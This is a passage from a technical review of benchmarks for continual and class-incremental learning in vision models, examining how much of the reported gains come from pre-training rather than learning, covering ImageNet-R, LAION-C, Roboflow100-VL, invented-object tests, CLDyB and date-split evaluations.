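OnlyPrompt also shows how little tuning these benchmarks need. With a single prompt of 768 numbers, it averaged 69.4% over nine benchmarks, about the same as HiDe-Prompt, which trains 384,000 numbers. L2P keeps a pool of prompts and is meant to select suitable ones for each image, but the selected prompts were nearly identical, and removing the selection raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 85.0% to 86.5%. If a prompt this small is enough, the network had probably learned most of what it needed in pre-training.

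One high score in the survey, 74.76% on ImageNet-R for a method called DAP, is an artefact of how the method was tested. DAP processed test images in batches from the same stage and took a vote across each batch, which in effect gave the model the group of classes to consider. When tested on one image at a time, it scored 37.99%.

The gains in more recent work can be broken down in the same way. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the model goes through the data only once and old classes can reappear among new ones. It starts from DualPrompt, which averaged 40.1% on ImageNet-R over the whole stream. Ignoring the scores of absent classes during training raised this to 45.6%. Also training the prompts on ImageNet photographs before the stream began then raised it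 to 50.9%. About half of the gain therefore came from correcting the classifier, and the rest from what amounts to more pre-training.

### From a large gap to new learning

The argument for using these benchmarks to measure learning is that their images are so different from ImageNet's that a network pre-trained on ImageNet lacks what it needs to classify them, so a method that scores well must have learned it while training on the new classes. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, describe ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as containing samples that ImageNet models "cannot handle".

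The "new" classes in these benchmarks are often ones the network has already seen. Every class in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A is also in ImageNet-1k, so when goldfish is introduced in stage seven, the network has already trained on hundreds of goldfish photographs. It can still learn from ImageNet-R what goldfish look like in embroidery, but ImageNet-A just adds more photographs, chosen because another network misclassified them. ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet-1k, so at least 87 of the 200 in the incremental version are new relative to that set. But the networks in these comparisons trained on ImageNet-21k, which probably includes most household objects.

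A frozen network may handle images well even when they are far from its pre-training data. Classifying by class averages was 84.38% accurate on VTAB's 50 classes and 73.15% accurate on OmniBenchmark's 300. Janson and colleagues got 79.84% on a sequence of five small datasets that includes handwritten digits and clothing, using a network pre-trained mostly on ordinary photographs.

Distance from ImageNet also did not predict how much tuning was useful. Thede and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance from ImageNet to four datasets, then increased the number of trainable parameters until accuracy began to fall. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are about equally far from ImageNet, at 55.7 and 51.4. Accuracy on ImageNet-R began to fall at around 38,000 parameters, while on ImageNet-A it held up past 150,000. DomainNet and ObjectNet are both at about 82, and the points at which their accuracy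 began to fall differed just as much. Four datasets are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support the idea that more distant datasets need more tuning.

The argument is weakest for the lowest scores, although they seem to support it most. A frozen network gets about half of ImageNet-A right. It may lack knowledge that the training images would supply, or the pictures may be hard for reasons that 30 more examples per class do not fix. APER's adapter gained almost nothing there, but EASE and OnlyPrompt gained several points, so training can make up some of the shortfall, though the frozen score alone isn't enough to tell how much.

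### Why a frozen score needs an upper bound

The missing figure is the accuracy of the same network when it trains on all the classes at once, known as joint training. Suppose a frozen network scores 50% on two benchmarks. If joint training reaches 52% on one and 80% on the other, the first has almost nothing to teach that network and the second has a great deal. A method's score can then be expressed as a share of the available room:

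share learned = (method − frozen) / (joint − frozen)

Janson and colleagues report all three figures on several benchmarks. The shares in the last column follow from their results.

| Benchmark | Frozen, class averages | L2P | Joint training | Share learned by L2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.70 | 83.83 | 90.85 | 2% |
| Five small datasets | 79.84 | 81.14 | 93.93 | 9% |
| ImageNet-R | 55.56 | 61.57 | 79.13 | 25% |

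The frozen model already had nearly all of L2P's 83.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a paper that gave only L2P's score would overstate how much it learned. On CoRe50, where the same 50 objects appear in changing surroundings, L2P scored 78.33% and the frozen baseline 83.23%. Janson and colleagues concluded that the pre-training data may already cover most of what such benchmarks contain. They asked for benchmarks that differ more from that data, and for methods that go well beyond what the pre-trained model can already do.

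ImageNet-R does better by this measure than sceptics might expect. It has 24 points of room for improvement below the joint-training score, and L2P gained a quarter of them. Neither of Zhou and colleagues' main comparisons includes joint training, so the equivalent room on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, OmniBenchmark and VTAB can't be calculated from them.

An upper bound is only useful if it starts from the same network. In *Continually Learning Representations at Scale*, Galashov, Mitrovic and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on frozen features, with a small number of replayed images from earlier stages. They scored up to 75.2% on CIFAR-100 with 20 stages, beating a published upper bound of 69.5%, but that bound came from a network without pre-training. Joint training also improves the features and the classifier together, so measuring the value of new features alone would require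 a further comparison with a linear classifier trained on the frozen features of all classes at once.

Galashov and colleagues also compared frozen and tuned features directly. They used a network pre-trained on ImageNet-1k without labels and an easier version of CIFAR-100, in which the model knows which group of classes each test image belongs to. With ten groups, frozen features scored 79.5% and ordinary fine-tuning 75.6%, but fine-tuning reached 83.3% when the network's learning rate was a tenth of the classifier's. With 20 groups, frozen features scored 86.2% and the best fine-tuning 87.0%. They concluded that there is "at best a small gap" between the two, and that such benchmarks cannot be used to study how a model keeps learning new features.

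The paper's own figures qualify this a little. Ordinary fine-tuning was 87.9% accurate when measured immediately after each of the ten groups, more than eight points above the frozen features. The network had learned useful new features, then lost the benefit as it trained on later groups. CIFAR-100 therefore gives a model something to learn, but the final score barely reflects it, so a method that learns nothing can score as well as one that learns and forgets.

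Galashov and colleagues expected frozen features to fail on tasks less similar to ImageNet, and tested four from VTAB. Pre-training usually helped, but a network trained from random weights did better than a pre-trained one at reporting the position of a simple shape. The incremental version of VTAB omits structured tasks like this. A benchmark made from them would be a much stricter test of whether a model can learn features it did not already have.

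### Removing the familiar classes

If shared classes explain the high frozen scores, pre-training without those classes should help much less. In *Open-World Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) manually removed 389 ImageNet-1k classes that matched or resembled classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. They pre-trained a small vision transformer on the remaining 611 classes and used it in existing continual learning methods.

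The gains were still large. Averaged over five experiments on the three datasets, the final accuracy of DER++, which stores some old images and trains on them again, rose from 46.88% without pre-training to 66.89% with it. PASS, which stores no images, rose from 32.42% to 68.25%. Pre-training may not account for all of the gain, because the pre-trained network stayed frozen apart from small trainable parts, whereas a network without pre-training has to train all its weights. But gains of 20 and 36 points are hard to attribute to that difference alone.

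This is good evidence that pre-training does more than expose a network to the test classes in advance, since features learned from 611 other classes help it separate classes it has never trained on. The result is also a problem for benchmark designers. Removing the classes shared with pre-training does not force a model to learn new features, so a benchmark made up entirely of new classes can still mostly test features the model already had.

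Kang and colleagues reused Kim's network in 2025 to check whether their method depended on overlap. The method's final accuracy was 81.0% on CIFAR-100, 74.8% on Tiny-ImageNet and 43.9% on ImageNet-R with their usual network, and 53.8%, 47.4% and 35.9% with Kim's. It remained ahead of competing methods on all three, and on a set of microscope images of colorectal cancer and healthy tissue, which have no counterpart in ImageNet.

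The smaller drop on ImageNet-R, eight points compared with 27 on the first two datasets, does not establish that ImageNet-R depends less on familiar classes. Kim and colleagues chose the 389 classes they removed for their overlap with the CIFAR datasets and Tiny-ImageNet, so any ImageNet-R class without a counterpart there stayed in the pre-training data. Their network is also smaller than the usual one, which could lower scores on any dataset. A direct control for ImageNet-R would be to pre-train two networks of the same design on equal numbers of photographs, excluding ImageNet-R's 200 classes from the data for one of them.

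### The case for keeping these benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues justify their choice of benchmarks by arguing that scores on the traditional ones are close to their limit, while the new ones leave room for improvement. Excluding DAP, the best final accuracy in their survey is 89.92% on CIFAR-100, 79.55% on OmniBenchmark, 74.56% on ImageNet-R, 62.84% on ObjectNet and 55.04% on ImageNet-A. Their argument holds for the last four, provided training can fix some of the remaining errors. It no longer holds for VTAB, where EASE reached 93.55%.

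The new benchmarks also show larger differences between methods. On ImageNet-R, the best method scores 20 points above the frozen baseline, compared with nine on CIFAR-100. This ranking is useful even if none of the material is new to the network. Someone who has to add classes to a pre-trained model but cannot keep the old images wants to know which method works best, and may not care whether the improvement comes from better features or a better classifier.

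But the order changes with the benchmark. RanPAC beats EASE on four of the seven and loses on the other three, as one would expect if the benchmarks measure different things. A single average over all seven would hide this. These results also don't show whether any such ranking carries over to other tasks.

The room for improvement also depends on the starting network. Zhou and colleagues tried SimpleCIL on ImageNet-R with ten networks. DINOv2, which was trained on far more images than the other image-only networks, came first, and CLIP did better than the transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Newer models trained on web data classify over 96% of ImageNet-R correctly without being given any examples. ImageNet-R can still separate continual learning methods largely because researchers have kept using a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

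## Test material made or chosen to be absent from web data

Drawings like those in ImageNet-R are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, but not to one trained on billions of web images. Testing web-trained models therefore requires material that the web largely lacks. Researchers have tried distorting ordinary photographs in ways that few people would post, collecting pictures of things that seldom appear online, and inventing objects.

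### Six artificial distortions

An old way to make a test is to distort existing photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, released in 2019, by adding noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five strengths. For years it was the standard test of whether a network trained on clean photographs could handle poor ones. But the web is full of poor photographs, and in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images similar to ImageNet-C's by searching LAION-400M for the names of its distortions and related terms.

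They designed LAION-C as a replacement, with six distortions that they hoped would be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of a photograph with a different picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched slides random rectangles sideways and misaligns the colours. The mildest version moves four rectangles by 8% of the image's width, and the strongest moves 20 by twice its width.
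- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as columns of short, slightly bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes the squares of a 14-by-14 grid alternately lighter and darker.

The mosaics and stickers add misleading detail, so a network has to use the picture as a whole. The lines and glitches destroy the textures that many networks rely on. The shapes hide about 62% of the object at the lowest strength and 93% at the highest, which tests whether a network can recognise the object from what remains.

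Each of the six distortions comes in five strengths. Li and colleagues set the highest strength so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could do no better than chance. To let people take the same test, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and snake. They discarded photographs that showed objects from two of these classes and kept 273 for each class. Applying every distortion at every strength produced 131,040 images.

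These images are meant to be new only in appearance. The classes and task are familiar, and the underlying photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Ramos and colleagues found near-identical copies of some of those photographs in LAION-400M, though presumably without the many stars and circles added to the test images.

### Distance from LAION

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is. One is their search of LAION, which found ImageNet-C's distortions there. They report no such search for LAION-C's six distortions. LAION probably contains some images resembling two of these, because people post photo mosaics and glitch art online, though perhaps not at the strengths LAION-C uses.

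Li and colleagues also compared accuracy on LAION-C and on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Good models' scores level off on ImageNet-C but are lower and differ much more on LAION-C, so the researchers infer that LAION-C is probably less familiar to the models. Low scores are weak evidence of novelty here, as they are for ImageNet-A, because enough ordinary noise would make ImageNet-C just as hard without making it any less familiar. Li and colleagues had also tuned LAION-C's distortions to make people or a network fail, so low scores at the highest strength were guaranteed.

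The best evidence is the Fréchet inception distance, which does not depend on accuracy. Li and colleagues measured it using features from a CLIP-trained network and found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. But the measure compares only the averages and spreads of whole collections. A million mosaics would barely shift the average of LAION's 400 million images, yet a network could learn a lot from them. Li and colleagues also give no figure for the undistorted photographs, so it is unclear how much of either distance comes from the distortions.

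LAION-C's distortions are probably less common in LAION than ImageNet-C's, but the evidence does not establish that they are absent. A stricter check would be to train a classifier to search LAION for them, as other researchers did for drawings. This should be easier than for drawings, because a program can generate as many training examples of each distortion as needed.

### People and models on the same images

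Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 university students. The students sat in a dark room and had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, then two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on distortions that were not in the test, so that they could not get used to the ones that were. Each student judged 600 images, which gave 11,400 answers in total.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The best model and the best person differ from row to row. The last row gives the accuracy of the best single model and the average of the six best human scores. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

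| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Best model | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 18.8 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4 | 98.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| All six | 19.9 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

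The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and far outperform them on the other three. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset of the images, above the average person but below the best.

The comparison favours the models somewhat. Each student apparently worked on only two distortions, so the best human score for each distortion is the best of about six, and only the students had time limits. But these advantages can hardly explain the models' leads of 18 to 41 points on the last three distortions.

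The overall winner belongs to a family of networks called EVA, which learn partly by filling in hidden patches of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this training helps with objects partly covered by stickers or shapes. If they are right, a distortion can be absent from the training images and still resemble something the network was trained to handle. Searching the training images would not reveal that resemblance.

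Models may also use the background to identify objects. When stickers hide nearly all of a boat, a visible strip of sea is still a good clue. LAION-C keeps ImageNet's objects in their usual surroundings, so models can still use the shortcuts that ObjectNet was built to remove.

To find out whether models and people make the same mistakes, Li and colleagues used a measure called error consistency:

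κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If both observers are right 60% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of images. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.38. If they make mistakes on exactly the same images, κ is 1. No model scored above about 0.45 when compared with people, so even the models that match human accuracy evidently recognise these images differently.

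LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models mostly in the same order. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs had the same order on both tests. Li and colleagues also report that the scores of nine LAION-trained models have a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. The 27-point figure probably includes differences between distortion strengths, because the four LAION-trained models with published averages all score between 36.4% and 57.3%.

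### Training on the distortions

Some of the images are so badly distorted that they might be unrecognisable. To test this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pre-trained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same six distortions applied. Its average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 87.7%, and its accuracy on Vertical Lines at the highest strength rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Mosaics at the highest strength remained difficult, with an accuracy of 47.7%.

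These scores are a minimum for what is possible, since Li and colleagues note that more careful training might do better, though they call the scores an upper bound for ordinary models. The experiment measures the same network's accuracy after it has trained on the material, which the main comparisons on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet do not. The 30-point gain means that the examples supplied something the network had lacked.

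The network learned to recognise images under six distortions. It already knew all 16 classes, so neither the original test nor the fine-tuning shows whether or how quickly a model can learn a new category. The experiment also doesn't show how quickly a network adapts to a new appearance, because it used hundreds of thousands of examples and didn't compare the results with training on fewer.

LAION-C will also lose its value as a test if developers train on its distortions, which anyone can do because Li and colleagues published the settings. They point out that some robustness techniques did well on ImageNet-C only because the techniques resembled its distortions, and they ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

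### Rare concepts from real projects

A test of category learning needs categories that the model cannot yet recognise. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Roboflow100-VL* that such categories will always exist, however large training sets become, because people keep some data offline and create more after a model is trained. They think models should learn new concepts from a written description and a few pictures, as people hired to label images do.

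Their benchmark tests object detection, in which a model has to draw a box around every object of interest and label it. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. For each class, average precision measures how well the model finds all the objects without adding false ones, giving more weight to boxes with higher confidence scores. The mAP averages this over all classes and over several overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, so a score of 50 does not mean that a model finds half the objects.

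The images come from Roboflow Universe, a site where people have shared more than 500,000 datasets they made for practical projects. Robicheaux and colleagues sorted the detection datasets by the number of stars users had given them, then went through the list by hand and removed datasets with common classes, watermarks or only one main object per picture. They spent 1,693 hours labelling, checking and preparing the 100 datasets they chose, which have 564 classes and 164,149 images.

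The datasets cover aerial pictures, documents, plants and animals, industry, medicine, sports and a mixed group. Many class names are hard to understand without an explanation. For example, "DIP" is a finger joint, a "block" is a move in volleyball, and a model must distinguish "soft plastic" from "hard plastic" in a pile of waste. Each class has a written description that GPT-4o drafted and people corrected.

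The benchmark has four settings, which differ in how many labelled examples a model may use. The table gives the best overall score in each setting and the same model's score on the medical datasets. GroundingDINO is a detector that takes class names as text. YOLOv8 and LW-DETR are smaller, faster detectors without text input.

| Setting | Labelled examples | Best model | All datasets | Medical |
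|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | GroundingDINO | 15.7 | 2.1 |
| Few-shot | About 10 objects per class | GroundingDINO, fine-tuned | 33.3 | 17.9 |
| Semi-supervised | 10% of the training images | YOLOv8 | 42.9 | 32.1 |
| Fully supervised | All training images | LW-DETR | 59.4 | 52.5 |

In the semi-supervised setting, a first network labels the remaining 90% of the images, and a second trains on the first network's most confident predictions. The table compares settings led by different models, so its scores don't show how one network improves with more labels. But a single version of YOLOv8 shows the same trend, scoring 21.1 with ten examples per class, 41.7 with 10% of the labels and 56.4 with all of them.

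These results make Roboflow100-VL a better test of learning than most benchmarks in use. Models start with low scores and improve a great deal with training, so the low starting scores are not due only to bad labels or unrecognisable objects. However, the benchmark does not test continual learning, because researchers train a separate copy of the model for each dataset and no copy has to stay accurate on one dataset while learning another.

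### Results from 2026

Detectors given ten examples per class now score considerably higher than they did in 2025. In *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026) started from the same version of GroundingDINO as Robicheaux and colleagues and raised its mAP from 15.7 to 41.9. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same detector reached 33.6. SAM 3, a newer model from Meta, rose from 14.3 to 35.7, but its developers chose their final version of the network differently, so the comparison is not exact.

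A detector of this kind normally passes its guesses through six layers, each refining the output of the one before. Yu and colleagues kept the first layer, ran the other five in parallel on its output and averaged the results, which makes the detector less likely to fit the quirks of a few examples. They also trained the later part of the network first and adjusted all the weights only when progress slowed.

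Ordinary fine-tuning closed 41% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the fully supervised score of 59.4, and the new method closed 60%. These shares are rough because the fully supervised score comes from a different network. The difference between the two methods is more reliable because both started from the same detector and the same few examples.

Large general-purpose models learn much less from the examples. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a subset of 20 datasets by putting the class descriptions and example images into the prompt, without changing the models' weights. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 with class names alone, 23.0 with descriptions and 23.9 with example images as well. Adding the images lowered the scores of all four models from Alibaba's Qwen series. A fine-tuned GroundingDINO scored 33.4 on the same subset.

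The winning team in a 2025 contest run by Robicheaux and colleagues set a still higher record on that subset, scoring 50.1, which is 16.8 points above the organisers' best result. Part of the gain may come from the detector's extra pre-training, first on five million web images and then on a million examples drawn from a Qwen model's output.

### Was the rarity measured?

Robicheaux and colleagues describe their concepts as "not typically found" in internet-scale training data, but they did not check this assumption by searching LAION or any other web collection for the images, the class names or similar pictures. Their four examples of such training data, which include COCO and Objects365, are all far smaller than LAION.

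The list of datasets also gives reason for doubt. Alongside brain scans and circuit boards, it includes penguins, bees, tomatoes, soda bottles, football players and scenes from the video game *Halo Infinite*. All 100 datasets were already public, so the argument that some data will always be offline or too recent, though sound, does not apply to them. Sorting by stars favoured the datasets that the most people had found.

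The other support for the claim is low zero-shot accuracy, which can have causes besides unfamiliar material. A model that can recognize finger joints may still fail to interpret the term "DIP". General-purpose models also tend not to output a confidence score for each box, which lowers their mAP even when the boxes are correct.

Gare and colleagues' main experiment helps separate these causes. Their method, DetPO, has a model look for objects in the labelled examples, shows it the worst mistakes and prompts it to rewrite the class description. For "soft plastic", the description grew to include crumpled sheets and loose fragments. The method also has the model rate its confidence in each box. This raised the score of a mid-sized Qwen3-VL model from 11.9 to 19.4, and a further check on each box raised it to 21.6. The weights never changed, so the model could already recognise much of what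 it had missed.

Qwen3-VL never scored above 1.3 on the medical datasets, whichever method wrote the prompt. Training on about ten examples per class, however, raised the medical score of Yu and colleagues' detector from 2.1 to 25.8, and full supervision gives over 50. The medical datasets are therefore the strongest evidence in Roboflow100-VL of material that models lack but can learn. The evidence is weaker for the industrial datasets, where the detector's score rose from 10.3 to 46.7, because better prompts also doubled Qwen3-VL's score.

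Roboflow100-VL will probably become less novel to models over time. Gare and colleagues warn that testing a closed model means sending the images to its developer, who may use them in later training. Newer versions of Gemini score higher on the benchmark than older ones. Robicheaux and colleagues regard this as real progress, but without access to the training data, nobody outside Google can tell how much of the improvement comes from familiarity with the benchmark.

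### Invented objects

A newly invented category cannot be in any earlier training set. *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces 90 objects with made-up names. Thirty are familiar things under a new name, such as a chair called "blomwich". Another 30 combine familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster. The last 30 are meant to resemble nothing that exists. An image generator drew them from descriptions of their outline, material, structure, surface and colours.

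The researchers then altered each object in 11 ways, such as changing its colour, deforming its shape or removing parts, with up to 20 steps of increasing severity. This brought the total to 19,176 images. They tested five vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

In one experiment, a model received a picture of the object with its made-up name, along with four other captioned pictures that looked as similar as possible. It then had to complete the caption for an altered version of the object. All five models used the new name most often for the wholly invented objects and least often for the familiar ones. Having an existing name for an object, such as "chair", evidently makes a model less likely to use a new one, such as "blomwich". Young children show a similar bias against giving a second name to something they can already name.

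In another experiment, people and models rated whether the original and altered pictures could share the same name, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Thirty people rated 800 of the pairs, with three ratings for each pair. The kinds of change that mattered most were largely the same for people and models, with removing parts mattering a great deal and changing the colour very little. But the models gave much higher ratings. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, while most models still gave between 4 and 6.

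By the last step, people also rated invented objects two points lower on average than familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on the type of object. The difference in people's ratings makes sense if they know that a chair without a leg is still a chair but can judge a new object only by its shape.

Some of the models' leniency may come from a general tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one Qwen model 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, it rated 30% of them a 6. A high rating from that model is therefore weak evidence that it has learned where a category ends.

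These objects are more likely than rare real ones to belong to a new category, though this isn't guaranteed. The image generator learned from existing pictures, so the materials and parts are familiar even if the combinations are not. One "fully novel" object has a wide cap, a spout and four legs, and could be mistaken for an unusual teapot. The researchers did not search for real objects that resemble their inventions.

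The learning they tested is also limited. The name and the picture are both in the prompt, so a model can succeed by finding the most similar picture and copying its caption. The model's weights do not change, so it does not retain the name in a new conversation.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to call shapes by arbitrary names: random codes, people's names such as "Mary" or ordinary words such as "cup". The training questions asked a model to name a shape, confirm a name, choose between several names or say which of two shapes had a given name. Afterwards, probes of a Qwen model's internal features were more accurate at every layer, so learning the names had apparently changed how the model represented the shapes as well as what it answered. However, each set had only ten names, while a typical class-incremental benchmark has 200 classes.

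## Tests that change with the model or require learning during the test

Even with unfamiliar material, a tester has to establish that a rise in accuracy came from learning during the test.

### Conditions for a test of learning

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for attributing an improvement to learning during a test. The benchmark tests general AI systems built on language models, not image classifiers, in six areas that include software, database queries and forecasts of disease outbreaks. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. If it works out the naming scheme early, it can answer later questions with fewer queries.

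The conditions can also apply to images. Suppose a goldfish breeder grades her fish from A to E by rules she has never published, and a model has to predict the grade from a photograph.

- Headroom: the model starts well below the best possible score, and general training cannot close the gap. A pre-trained network recognises the goldfish but has had no chance to learn the breeder's rules.
- Shared structure: something learned from one case helps with others. For example, the symmetry of the tail may count for more than colour in every variety of goldfish.
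- Feedback: earlier cases supply information that the model can use later. After each answer, the breeder gives the correct grade.

If a model has no room to improve during the test, one that learns well looks the same as one with better pre-training. If the grades followed no rule, the model could only memorise individual fish. Asawa and colleagues argue that combining questions from existing benchmarks can't produce such a test, because the benchmark makers chose those questions to be varied and independent.

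To measure learning, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same cases, once with access to its earlier experience and once without:

gain = score with experience − score without experience

The normalised gain is the gain as a share of the room for improvement, calculated as for L2P but with the best possible score in place of joint training. If the model grades 25% of the goldfish correctly without experience and 60% with it, and the best possible score is 95%, the normalised gain is 35/70, or 50%. The best system in the first results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, had a normalised gain of 25.4%. Systems with purpose-built memories did worse.

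Some newer image tests require the model to learn from the prompt. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn a rule from images, manuals or videos and apply it to a new case. The question does not state the rule. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests whether a model can identify an unfamiliar visual concept from one image that fits it and a few that do not. In the second test, several families of vision-language models had trouble combining the evidence from more than one image that did not fit.

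Each case in these tests supplies its own material to learn from. *What Makes a Gavagai?* lists this as a limitation, because a model never has to retain what it learned in one episode for the next.

### How CLDyB searches for hard tasks

The fixed splits used in class-incremental learning become easier as pre-trained networks improve. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *CLDyB* by choosing each new task to be difficult for the models in their current state. They assembled a pool of 26 datasets with 2,403 classes and about 2.5 million images. Each sequence has ten tasks of 20 classes, and the main experiments start from a mid-sized vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

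The first task is random. For each later one, the program goes through four steps:

1. It assembles candidate tasks from classes that the models are likely to confuse. It picks one class at random, then keeps adding the class whose average features are most similar to those of the classes already chosen. A task that starts with goldfish is therefore more likely to include carp than buses.
2. It groups the candidates by which models find them hard, using a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on each model's features. It then picks a group at random and draws a task from it, so that one common kind of difficulty does not crowd out the others.
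3. It looks ahead with a tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. It tries out a candidate, trains the models on it, and estimates how hard the sequence would become after one further task.
4. It trains all the models on the best candidate and starts again with their updated features.

The search favours tasks with a high reward:

reward = average forgetting − average learning accuracy

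Learning accuracy is a model's accuracy on a task immediately after training on it, and forgetting is how far that accuracy has fallen since. Suppose a model scored 90% on its first task. After training on candidate task A, it scores 60% on A and 70% on the first task. Forgetting is 20 points and average learning accuracy is 75%, so the reward is 20 − 75 = −55. If it trains on candidate task B instead, it scores 50% on B and 60% on the first task. The reward is then 30 − 70 = −40, which is higher, so the program ranks B above A.

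Chen and colleagues searched for hard sequences using five continual learning methods, and the sequences they found were also hard for four methods not used in the search. Across all nine methods, final accuracy was 26% lower than on random sequences from the same pool. When they added computer-generated pictures of new animals to the pool, the program often chose them and accuracy fell further.

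But the reward does not distinguish tasks that a model has yet to learn from tasks that no model could learn. If two datasets in the pool had separate classes for the same dish, those classes would have very similar features and the program would tend to put them together, although no model could learn to tell them apart. CLDyB's low scores therefore do not show how much of the shortfall training could remove. Joint training on each finished sequence would measure this.

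Chen and colleagues' main evidence for CLDyB's reliability is that its ranking of methods nearly matches their ranking on held-out tasks. They ranked seven methods on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and CLDyB, and on randomly ordered held-out tasks from datasets that none of these benchmarks use. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R each had a rank correlation of 0.643 with the held-out tasks, where 1 means the same order. CLDyB had a correlation of 0.964, and its order differed only in the bottom two methods, which were swapped.

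Seven methods are a small sample, and one of them accounts for much of the difference. Experience replay, which retrains on stored images, came last on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R but fourth on the held-out tasks. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.77 for both older benchmarks and falls slightly to 0.94 for CLDyB. Chen and colleagues copied the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R scores from earlier papers but did their own runs on CLDyB and the held-out tasks. CLDyB may agree better with the held-out tasks partly because both used the same settings.

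Even a reliable ranking would not show that the test material was absent from the models' pre-training data. Such contamination was one of the main reasons for building CLDyB, but Chen and colleagues admit that they cannot measure it without access to that data. They also admit that measures of difficulty may not separate contamination from other things that make a task hard or easy. ImageNet-A has the same problem.

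CLDyB also does not measure whether earlier tasks help with later ones. A tester could measure this by training a fresh copy of the original network on each chosen task alone and comparing it with the network trained on the whole sequence, with both choosing among the same 20 classes. The difference would correspond to Asawa and colleagues' gain.

### Splitting by date

A photograph taken after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its training data. This is a stronger guarantee than a search for copies, and it works even when the data are secret, provided the developer reports the cutoff date correctly. But it guarantees only that the photograph is new to the model, not that its subject is. A model trained years ago has probably seen many chairs like one photographed today.

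*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) dated 12.7 billion image-text pairs by the month they first appeared in Common Crawl, from 2014 to 2022. The dates are approximate because people also post old pictures. The paper then compared OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data end in 2020, with open versions trained on data up to 2022. The main task was retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

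On image-caption pairs from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's models did about 8% worse than newer models, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. On recognising ImageNet's classes in timestamped web images, the average difference was only about 1%, but it was about 4% for motor vehicles. Most categories had changed little, but cars had new designs and "mask" had come to mean a surgical mask more often than a costume.

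The 8% may overstate the effect of time. Garg and colleagues removed the test pairs from their own training sets but could not do so for the open models they downloaded. Some of those models had trained on data from the same pool as the test, possibly including some of the test pairs. On standard ImageNet variants, OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust than the newer ones, so those tests showed no sign of an effect of time.

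Garg and colleagues also trained their own models year by year, which avoids the problem of leaked test pairs. After training on each year's data, they tested the model on retrieval from that year and from later years. The table gives average scores for models that kept training on all the old data along with the new.

| Source of the data | Years covered | Same year as the latest training data | Later years |
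|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 2008–2014 | 60.2 | 27.6 |
| Reddit | 2011–2020 | 43.2 | 33.4 |
| Common Crawl, largest run | 2014–2022 | 68.5 | 57.1 |

Scores were 10 to 33 points lower on later data, but the passage of time explains only part of the drop. The average for later years includes a model from the first year once for every later year and leaves out the model from the last year, so it gives more weight to early models, which had trained on less data.

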